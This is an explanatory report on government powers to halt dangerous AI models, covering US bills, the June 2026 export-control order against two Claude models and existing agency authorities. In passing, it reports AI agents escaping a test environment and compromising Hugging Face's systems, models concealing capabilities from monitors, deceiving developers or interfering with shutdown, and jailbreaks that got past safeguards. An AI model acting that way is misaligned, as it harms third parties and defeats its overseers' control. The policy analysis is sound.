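# Which agency should have the power to halt a dangerous AI model

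## What it means to halt an AI model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs them. A developer produces the weights by training the model on data, and people use the model to write, program or carry out tasks on a computer. A halt order is a binding government instruction to suspend, restrict or withdraw such a model. The most likely targets are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which laws usually define by the computing power or money used to train them.

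Governments have long ordered dangerous medicines and aircraft out of use, but few have written rules for doing the same to an AI model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven, none of which fully specifies when operation may resume. Models are also difficult to halt in practice because one model can be on its developer's servers and on thousands of strangers' computers at the same time.

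### How a model reaches its users

Most people use frontier models that are hosted, meaning they run on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Users reach them through a website, an app or an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Because the weights stay on the servers, the developer can cut off one customer or all of them, and a government with authority over the developer can make it do so. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) regard this as a standing risk for every country without its own frontier developer, since a foreign developer's home government can end access within days and without notice.

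When a developer offers a model through a cloud company, halting it involves a second company. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from several developers to business customers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon runs each developer's models in dedicated accounts inside its own network, and the developers cannot access those accounts. To stop a model there, a government must order Amazon to act, or order the developer to withdraw the model and rely on Amazon to remove it.

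An open-weight model has weights that the developer publishes for anyone to copy and run. A government can order the developer to take the files down. It could in principle order download sites to do the same, though Perez found no instrument addressed to the sites that distribute models. Neither order affects the copies already on other people's machines, and anyone who holds a copy can train away its safeguards. A recall, which means taking back a product that has already reached users, is fully possible only while the developer holds the only copies. A private copy on a customer's own infrastructure is an intermediate case, because the developer at least knows who the customer is. Freshfields, a law firm, lists such copies among the European Commission's examples of how a model comes to market.

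The open-weight gap matters more as these models improve. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

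Developers also run their own models internally, often before any release, and this can harm outsiders too. In July 2026, as Perez recounts, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (models with tools, working largely on their own) got out of a test environment, and some 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A power to take products off the market may not cover a model that its developer hasn't yet put there. EU law covers some internal use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model in internal processes can count as placing it on the market if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights.

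Stopping an AI agent's model does not always stop the agent's work. Perez lists six sites at which someone could interrupt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies usually control these sites. If the developer stops the model from answering, the customer's program keeps running, and other systems may still carry out instructions the program has already issued. Stopping the model also does not reverse payments already made. No instrument in Perez's survey provides for a halt at several of these sites at once.

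### From a blocked account to a withdrawn model

A halt order can be much milder than switching a model off. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the work that depends on it to an earlier version. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had already proposed a similar set of measures for developers' own use.

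Blocking an account is the mildest step. It suits cases where one customer misuses an otherwise sound model, but it achieves little once the dangerous method is public. Disabling a capability goes further. The developer might turn off the model's web access or filter out requests about pathogens, while leaving everything else running. Filters are weak against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and a jailbreak is a common reason for wanting a halt.

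An order can also limit who may use the model, for instance to vetted security companies. This works only if the developer can tell its users apart. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a US ban on foreign users of two models became a shutdown for everyone in June 2026 because Anthropic could not distinguish users by nationality. The measures described so far are all restrictions, which leave the rest of the service running. Returning to an older version also keeps a service available to customers, as long as the new version introduced the fault and the old one still works.

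A suspension stops all use of a model for a time. A withdrawal takes the model off offer with no date for its return.

Severe measures can themselves do harm, since a hospital or a bank may have built the model into its daily work. The Kill Switch bill would have the Secretary consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants the law to match the measure to the danger: a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, temporary restrictions and controlled access for a high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass, and an emergency order for an acute threat to national security. One objection is that officials cannot judge a frontier model's danger in the 72 hours Rasser would allow for an emergency review, when developers study their own models for months. Rasser replies that the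 agency would only be checking one specific claim against test results it already held. That reply is persuasive for a jailbreak that somebody can demonstrate, but less so for a danger that the earlier tests did not cover.

### Why testing, reporting and fining are different powers

A government body may know a great deal about a dangerous model and still have no power to stop it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) highlights a clause that disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. If a federal tester discovered during the access period that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, nothing in the framework would let the tester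 hold back the release.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. But Perez finds no authority in either statute to interrupt the model during or after such an incident.

Fines work by changing a company's incentives. They usually follow an investigation, by which time the harm may have happened, and a rich company can pay and carry on. They are better used to back up a halt order. Under the Kill Switch bill, a company that disobeyed an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The EU relies on fines even more. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Perez notes that the request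 is backed by a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the power to evaluate a model is separate from the power to request measures.

Rasser argues that a country needs both an evaluator and an authority to act on its findings, and that creating one does not create the other. If the evaluator has no legal authority behind it, the government is left to use emergency tools that Congress wrote for other purposes. An authority also needs a credible evaluator, because otherwise no tested findings support its orders.

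Perez provides some evidence on how often legal power is what is missing. Perez used two language models to code about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms and kept 1,213 for analysis. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but some necessary element was absent, and in 506 of the 632 that element was legal or institutional authority. For autonomous agents, the missing element was usually technology (30 of 35 such cases). The overall share should be treated with caution, because Perez classified harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, and the database contains many of them. It is also weak evidence about frontier models in particular.

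### The seven parts of a halt power

A law that grants a halt power has to specify who decides and the trigger, meaning the facts required before an agency may act. It also has to specify how sure of those facts the agency must be and whose evidence counts. Perez discusses whose knowledge counts under a separate heading, with good reason, since the developer often knows the most about the model and has the most to lose from the order. The law must also set the order's scope and duration, the body that reviews it, and the conditions for restarting the model.

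Two American bills, the Kill Switch bill and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), illustrate the seven parts. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It includes a provisional order, a short-lived halt order that an agency issues before the full finding or hearing.

| Part | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA |
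| Trigger | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | An incident that has already occurred, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or interference with a shutdown |
| Proof | A written finding with facts and reasons; a preliminary determination for a provisional order | A determination by the Secretary, with no stated standard of evidence |
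| Scope | All or part of development, deployment and internal use, including modified versions | Action in proportion to the incident, from suspending accounts to full shutdown |
| Duration | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding | No stated limit |
| Review | A hearing at the Commerce Department; a federal court once the order is final | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days |
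| Restart | The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its stated conditions or the risk has passed | No stated conditions |

The proposals differ more in what triggers a halt than in who orders it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could act before anything had gone wrong, but only against a very large danger. The Kill Switch bill requires an incident, but the incident need not injure anyone. For example, a model that conceals a capability from a monitoring system would qualify. Where the right-hand column is blank, the order has no end date or restart conditions, so a company under it would not know what it had to fix.

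### The agencies with a claim

If no law says which agency can halt an AI model, agencies use the powers they already have. A cyberspace regulator, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, supervises online services and content and may be able to suspend a service. A telecom regulator oversees networks and can sometimes make carriers block a service, which cuts off users inside the country but leaves the model running elsewhere.

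Consumer protection agencies act against unsafe or misleading products. Their claim is strong when a developer has misled buyers about safety, and weaker when the model works as advertised. A privacy regulator can order a company to stop handling personal data unlawfully. That may take a chatbot offline, but the legal argument will be about data, even if the danger is something else.

An export-control agency decides which goods, software and technology may go to foreign buyers. Its authority over hosted models is uncertain because, according to a Harvard Law Review essay, it is unsettled whether a developer "exports" anything when its model answers a foreign user's prompt. Homeland security agencies protect infrastructure and respond to emergencies. National security agencies may have secret intelligence about who is exploiting a model but be reluctant to show it to the developer or a court.

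A dedicated AI regulator has the most direct claim to the power to halt a model, because overseeing models is its sole job. The clearest example is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models.

When several agencies could claim the power to halt a model, each may wait for another to act. Perez counts five senior officials with AI security tasks under the June executive order, none of whom is the lead. The FRONTIER Act would settle the matter for imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Act's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

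### What one order would reach

Suppose a company called Tarn sells a model, Heron 2, by subscription. A cloud company also offers Heron 2 from its own servers. Tarn published the weights of the older Heron 1 a year ago, and thousands of people have downloaded them. Someone finds a jailbreak that gets Heron 2 to write working attacks on hospital networks, and an agency orders Tarn to suspend public access to Heron 2.

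Subscribers lose access as soon as Tarn complies. Tarn's own engineers keep theirs, because the order covers only public access. The cloud company's customers may keep theirs too, if the order binds Tarn alone and the cloud company is slow to cooperate. An order on the FRONTIER Act's terms would also bind anyone who knew of the order and acted together with Tarn in the deployment, probably including the cloud company. If a delivery firm had built an agent on Heron 2, the agent's program would still be running on the firm's own server, with yesterday's bookings in place.

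Heron 1 is a different model, so the order does not apply to it. The agency could issue a second order naming Heron 1, and Tarn would then delete the model's download page. Under the FRONTIER Act's wording, that order would also cover modified versions of Heron 1, but it would not bind any more people. It would probably not cover someone with no connection to Tarn who runs a modified copy at home. If Heron 1 can produce the same attacks, the hospitals need a warning and a patch, whatever happens to Heron 2.

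## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

The one large case of a government halting an AI model took place in the United States in June 2026, under export-control law. The Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Counts of 19 days end on 1 July, when one of the models became available to the public again.

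### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, hazardous biology or copying the model and pass them to an older, weaker model. It released Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted, to a small group of companies that defend software and infrastructure. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win a bounty for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and none had succeeded. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic warned at launch that it probably could not prevent them all.

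Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a narrower jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify flaws in software, a task its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to media reports collected in Nolan's *A warning from Amazon* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon was testing on its own initiative or at the government's request.

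Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull the model.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not tell which users were foreign, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

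### The negotiation

Anthropic's engineers talked with officials almost every day after that, and on Monday 15 June they met at the Commerce Department. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts soon signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

The Commerce Department first eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. About 100 vetted US institutions could use the model again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The version with fewer safeguards presumably returned first because officials could vet its users one by one, which was not possible for the public using Fable 5.

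According to GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models*, Lutnick told Anthropic in a third letter on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to decide which other American and foreign partners should have Mythos 5.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The classifier is close to the patch that Rasser recommends for a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic's account does not explain why the model had to be offline while it was built. Officials might answer that leaving Fable 5 running would have left the flaw open to exploitation for two more weeks.

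Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and computing power for government testing. These promises had little to do with this one flaw. Lutnick noted in the letter of 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Whether officials made any of this a condition of lifting the order is not public. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick explained the restoration by saying that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, without identifying a test the model had passed.

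### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the government's side in a post on X. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. By his account, the administration then reluctantly turned to export controls. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks describing the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". White House officials also told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them.

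Anthropic disputed both the danger and the process. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic was slightly less dismissive on 30 June, when it disclosed that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said it had given the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

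Both sides agree that Amazon got past a safeguard. Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence available of how much that mattered, though Anthropic's own product was at stake. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's evaluation unit, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter. Sacks's claim, however, was about a single gap, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have a bad one.

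The dispute over the warning Anthropic received is harder to settle, because a 90-minute deadline and hours of pleading could both have happened on the same Friday. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved it. No law provided for such approval, so its significance is unclear.

Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company, and nobody has published evidence for or against the suspicion.

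The government never published the order, Amazon's report, its own technical assessment or the facts behind its fear of foreign military use. The order became public when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, faced questions about this in Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such work. The letter came less than two days after Jassy's warning. CAISI could have drawn on earlier testing of Fable 5, but it had little time to study the jailbreak.

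Because the evidence was secret, people looked for other motives. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a supply-chain risk. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a federal judge ruled against the attempt in August. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

### How an export rule became a halt order

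Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's bureau, can send one privately, and it takes effect immediately. These letters usually concern computer chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes letters that require a licence to deal with particular buyers, mostly in China. The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreign national.

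According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries. It defines that use narrowly, as helping to make, run or maintain listed military equipment in support of an armed service's intelligence arm. Lutnick mentioned the risk of diversion to such users but did not explain which of their activities the models would assist.

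The order's worldwide reach is also hard to reconcile with a rule about named countries. Commerce could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere, so only a worldwide rule would work. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives that concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using this ground against every foreign person regardless of country.

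The other provision is a statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. The text that LegalFix reproduces allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which sounds like Lutnick's letter. But the same sentence applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, in GovInfo's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, sets up a process in which several departments identify the technology together, and which must include a period for public comment. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had complied with the interagency and notice requirements. Kessler later told Congress that an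 "is informed" letter needs no interagency review. That may be true of letters under the regulation, but it does not explain how the models qualified under the statute.

### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions control exports, so the order also depended on Anthropic exporting something when a foreigner used Fable 5. Sending an item out of the country is an export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which it calls a "deemed export". For example, giving a secret chip design to a Chinese engineer in Texas counts as exporting it to China.

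Rozenshtein considers three things that Commerce might be treating as the export: the weights, the model's answers and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave the servers, so a control on them would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees and not to ordinary users. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

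The case for treating answers as exports rests on the definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, its answer might qualify as technology, and sending that answer to a foreigner would then be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick placed the licence requirement on the models and named no controlled item that their answers would help to build. It also points out that most of the forbidden answers did not exist yet. BIS has said that potential access alone to technology is not a release.

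A user of Fable 5 types a prompt and gets a reply, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore concludes that calling this a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". BIS's record supports this conclusion. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks that power now, although legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

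Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If a rival can extract the model's abilities this way, access begins to look like a transfer. The danger is real enough that Anthropic built a classifier against it. The essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly exempts object code. If laborious extraction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's replies one.

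Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay disagree less than they appear to. On 15 June, a day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" but also thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. On that view, the government could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, on the grounds that Fable's filters were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreigners. The essay relies on the letter's wording, which does not limit the order to dangerous answers. Based on the texts now public, the essay has the better argument about ordinary users. The government had a stronger case on the weights and Anthropic's foreign staff, but an order limited to those would have left Fable 5 online.

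### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company and Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had employees in Canada, and it told the court that Fable 5 was integral to building and running its platform. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export rules. It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the President's emergency economic powers.

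Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane, its lawyers' firm, announced the outcome on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). In it, Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* sets no precedent for or against another such letter. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning behind the letter could extend to any company selling AI-driven cloud products abroad, particularly security tools that find software flaws.

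### The order against the seven parts of a halt power

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. The June order had two of the seven parts of a halt power in full.

| Part | In the June order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce, under rules that BIS administers | Present |
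| Trigger | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence, with no stated link to the jailbreak | Partly present |
| Proof | No standard of evidence and no supporting findings | Missing |
| Scope | Two named models; all foreign nationals, worldwide | Present |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | Missing |
| Review | A licence application to the department that issued the order | No independent review |
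| Restart | No stated conditions | Missing |

The order came quickly because it was clear who had the authority to issue it. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review export licence applications, but none of them had to sign Lutnick's letter. The order's scope was also clear, but it hardly matched the effect, because an order about foreigners cut off Americans as well.

The trigger is more troublesome because the legal test differed from the actual worry. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests the government might have applied. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do more than other available tools already allow. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models would then nearly settle the matter in the company's favour. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough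 to justify action, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks the capability test is worth considering because a government that waits for proof may act only after the ability has spread.

Some evidence suggests that the government was applying a capability test. According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that other models had not exceeded Mythos's level and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. But Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Developers therefore cannot tell whether the government objected to how capable the model was or to the fact that its filter could be bypassed.

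The four members of Congress asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of those who prepared them. They also asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard. An agency required to give written findings would have had to answer much of this in the order itself.

Applying for a licence was a poor substitute for review. Anthropic would have been applying to the department that had just stopped it, and under 744.22 BIS considers applications with a presumption of denial. Negotiation was more promising, but nobody had said what would end it. The members of Congress had to ask Lutnick which criteria would restore access and who in the administration would decide. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he expressly reserved the right to revise the licence requirements and to change the list of approved users "at any time".

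The order has also changed what "voluntary" means for other developers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that, on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

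## Checking which United States agencies can already act

No federal statute lets an agency suspend an American-made AI model only because the model is dangerous. Officials have to use a law that Congress wrote for another problem, as Lutnick did with export controls in June 2026.

The most useful list of candidates comes from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) ranked existing powers by how well they could help the government track or license AI. They concluded that those powers could not support a complete licensing system, but expected the government to make more use of export controls. They also noted that the export rules generally exempt software its owner has published, a gap the June dispute did not test, so the power that halted Fable 5 would probably fail against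 an open-weight model. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

### Commerce and Treasury: laws about foreign threats

Besides export controls, the Commerce Department has technology supply-chain rules, 15 C.F.R. Part 791. These let it ban dealings in information technology from suppliers that a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. In June 2024 Commerce used them to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, and to stop Kaspersky from updating copies already installed in the United States. A similar order against Moonshot could cut American businesses off from the company's hosted service. It would do much less to restrict Kimi K3's weights, which people can copy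 without dealing with Moonshot.

The Commerce Department's rules don't cover a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google unless an adversary country has some control over the supplier. The process can also take months, because the department normally makes an initial finding, gives the company 30 days to respond and then makes a final decision.

The supply-chain rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which is also the Treasury's main sanctions law. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Treasury can freeze property and forbid transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. It could act within a day against a foreign developer or a foreign group misusing an American model. It usually could not act against an American company serving American customers, though it might try to justify doing so by citing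 the company's foreign users or shareholders.

IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials" in any format. Two federal courts relied on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Legion made the same argument about Fable's answers. The Treasury could reply that its sanctions regulations generally do not exempt material that did not yet exist when the parties made their deal, and that a chatbot writes its answers on demand. That reply is weaker for published weights, which already exist.

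### The President and the FCC: emergency powers over industry and networks

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the President direct private industry during the Korean War. Title I allows the President to put defence contracts ahead of other work and to allocate materials, services and facilities. Bullock and colleagues describe how a president might extend it to AI. The government could reserve scarce chips for companies that met licence conditions, or order a company without a licence to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. Both measures would mainly slow the development of new models. An order reallocating the servers that run a released model would come closer to halting it, but no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

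Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from companies. President Biden used it to order developers to report safety-test results, but Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Critics said that the Act is about production and cannot justify restrictions. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing, because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, read the Act more narrowly and think that forcing developers to hand over a model does not fit neatly into any part of it. The critics' argument is stronger against a halt than against testing, because switching a product off is not a step in making it. Officials would also have to confirm that the part of the Act they wanted to use was still in force, since Congress's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

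The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees carriers, radio transmitters and communications equipment, and a hosted model is none of these. The FCC can withdraw a carrier's authorisation, as it did with China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2021, and refuse to approve equipment. It would also struggle to make internet providers block a model, because a federal appeals court held in January 2025 that broadband access is an "information service", which puts it beyond the commission's strongest powers.

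Section 606(c) of the same law, the Communications Act, lets the President seize or shut down certain devices in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues say these might include computers and servers, but they think the government is unlikely to use the provision. Ball and Frazier expect that courts would reject both this provision and IEEPA as grounds for compulsory testing. Shutting down servers to stop a model could also shut down many other services that run on them.

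### Homeland Security: orders to federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can act quickly, but it has authority only over the government's own computers. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553, the department can issue emergency directives and longer-term "binding operational directives" to civilian agencies. In 2017 the department used a binding operational directive to make those agencies remove Kaspersky's software, seven years before the Commerce Department banned its sale to everyone else. If a model became dangerous, CISA could tell civilian agencies to disconnect it within days. Military and intelligence systems would be exempt, and companies and the public could keep using the model.

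CISA can also help potential victims. Ball and Frazier suggest that the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities could count as a likely "significant incident" under the Homeland Security Act. That would let CISA draw on a federal response fund to check networks for weaknesses and protect them. Such help would be especially valuable after the release of dangerous open weights.

### The FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission

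Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction while it pursues a case, and a judge can grant one within days. The FTC has also ended the use of AI systems through settlements. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

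The FTC has to show that a company mistreated consumers, as both of these companies allegedly had. That would be easy with a developer that claimed to have safeguards it lacked. It would be harder with Anthropic, which warned at Fable 5's launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak. The FTC could argue instead that releasing the model was unfair, but it would have to prove that the release was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the model's benefits did not outweigh it. Proving all this in an emergency would be hard, particularly if the feared victims are hospitals or power companies.

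The FTC's willingness to act also changes with its leadership. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from selling a tool that generated customer reviews. In December 2025 it set that order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall after a hearing, and it can go directly to court over a product that poses an imminent risk of death or severe injury. Its statute defines a consumer product as an "article", or a component of one, for use in a home, a school, recreation or similar settings. An AI model inside a talking toy fits that definition fairly easily. It is unsettled whether a chatbot on a website does, and the word "article" suggests a physical object. Even if the commission established that a chatbot qualifies, it would have little authority over a model sold only to businesses or one whose main danger was hacking.

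### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In March 2026 the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) ordered the products of Anthropic, an American AI company, removed from its systems because of a disagreement over contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic would not let the department use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". After Anthropic refused to drop those limits, Secretary Pete Hegseth determined on 3 March that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

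Anthropic had to challenge the government's use of two statutes in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from contracts for national security systems. Anthropic contested its designation under this statute in California, along with Trump's separate government-wide ban on its products. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it required notice. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Lin also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious". Lin noted that officials were meanwhile discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos, which made it hard to believe that they feared sabotage.

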